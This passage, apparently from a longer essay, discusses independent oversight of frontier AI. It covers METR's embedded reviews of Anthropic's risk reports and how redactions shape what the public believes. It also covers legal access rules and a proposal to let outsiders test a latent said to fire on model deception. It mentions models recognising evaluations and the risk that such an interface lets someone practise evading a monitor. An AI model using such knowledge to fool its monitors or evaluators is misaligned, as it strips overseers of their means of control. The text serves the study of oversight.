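In October 2026 METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a public reader would suppose.

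That last finding came from private documents about how the company monitors its models, so no atlas could have produced it. But the reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they couldn't check its claims against the models' activations. One of the report's stated limitations is that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. The Jacobian lens is an obvious tool for investigating this, but an evaluator would have to run it on the models the report covers.

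Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say that its comments led only to minor changes that did not affect their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, and such a review depends on the company's willingness to agree to the terms.

The terms improved that month. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It said it couldn't publish all its evidence, since some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. The first results, published on 5 November, concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration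 at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Those redactions can change what a reader believes, as the commentator Markus Brinsa shows in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic said in its public report that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its best estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early warning threshold.

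Private review has also led to criticism of a company's reasoning. In a review published in May, METR found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR expected the public version to change as a result.

Critics doubt that this amounts to independent oversight. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but banks can't dismiss their supervisors. Ajeya Cotra raises a more fundamental objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). No settled methods exist for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an evaluator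 can't check a company's claim against an accepted standard. Such standards will be hard to develop if only a few people see the evidence. Open atlases have an advantage here because anyone can see how a test was done and dispute it.

### What the law requires

Existing rules don't give most outsiders access to a frontier model's internals. The European Union's AI Act comes closest. Article 92 lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to do so, and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. That access could extend to activations, but the power belongs to the Commission, so a researcher who doubts a published latent can't invoke it.

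The EU's voluntary 2025 AI code of practice asks signatories to give independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, those models' written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. It doesn't ask for access to activations. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and say how far they used outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to give any evaluators access. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the companies decide what those evaluators may see.

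### Four levels of access

| Access | Example | Who chooses the inputs | What it can test | What stays untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published examples | Latents from Claude 3 Sonnet | The developer | Whether a label fits the examples shown | Whether it fits any other text |
| Open-weight atlas | Gemma Scope 2 | Anyone | Whether a latent fires on new text, and what steering with it does | Whether a closed model works the same way |
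| Hosted interface to a closed model's internals | One steered version of Claude, for a day in 2024 | Anyone, within the developer's limits | Whether a published claim about the closed model holds on new text | Whether the hosted copy matches the deployed model |
| Evaluators inside the company | METR at Anthropic | The evaluators, under agreed terms | Whether private evidence supports the company's conclusions | For the public, whether the evaluators judged it well |

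The third level barely exists, although it would suit the kind of claim found in atlases. Suppose a company says that a latent in its newest model fires only when the model is being deceptive. If an interface returned that one latent's activation on any text, a sceptic could test it on 300 ordinary, honest exchanges. If the latent fired on 1% of such exchanges, the chance of seeing no firings would be about 5%, so seeing none would be good evidence that the true rate is below 1%. The sceptic could then write harder cases, such as a novelist asking for a liar's dialogue.

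Companies have reasons to hesitate to share activations, which could help a competitor copy a model or let someone use the interface to practise evading a monitor. Returning a single rounded number for a few published latents, with a daily limit, would reduce both risks. Users would still have to trust that the company was running the same model it sells, but an evaluator with METR's kind of access could check that by comparing the two sets of weights.
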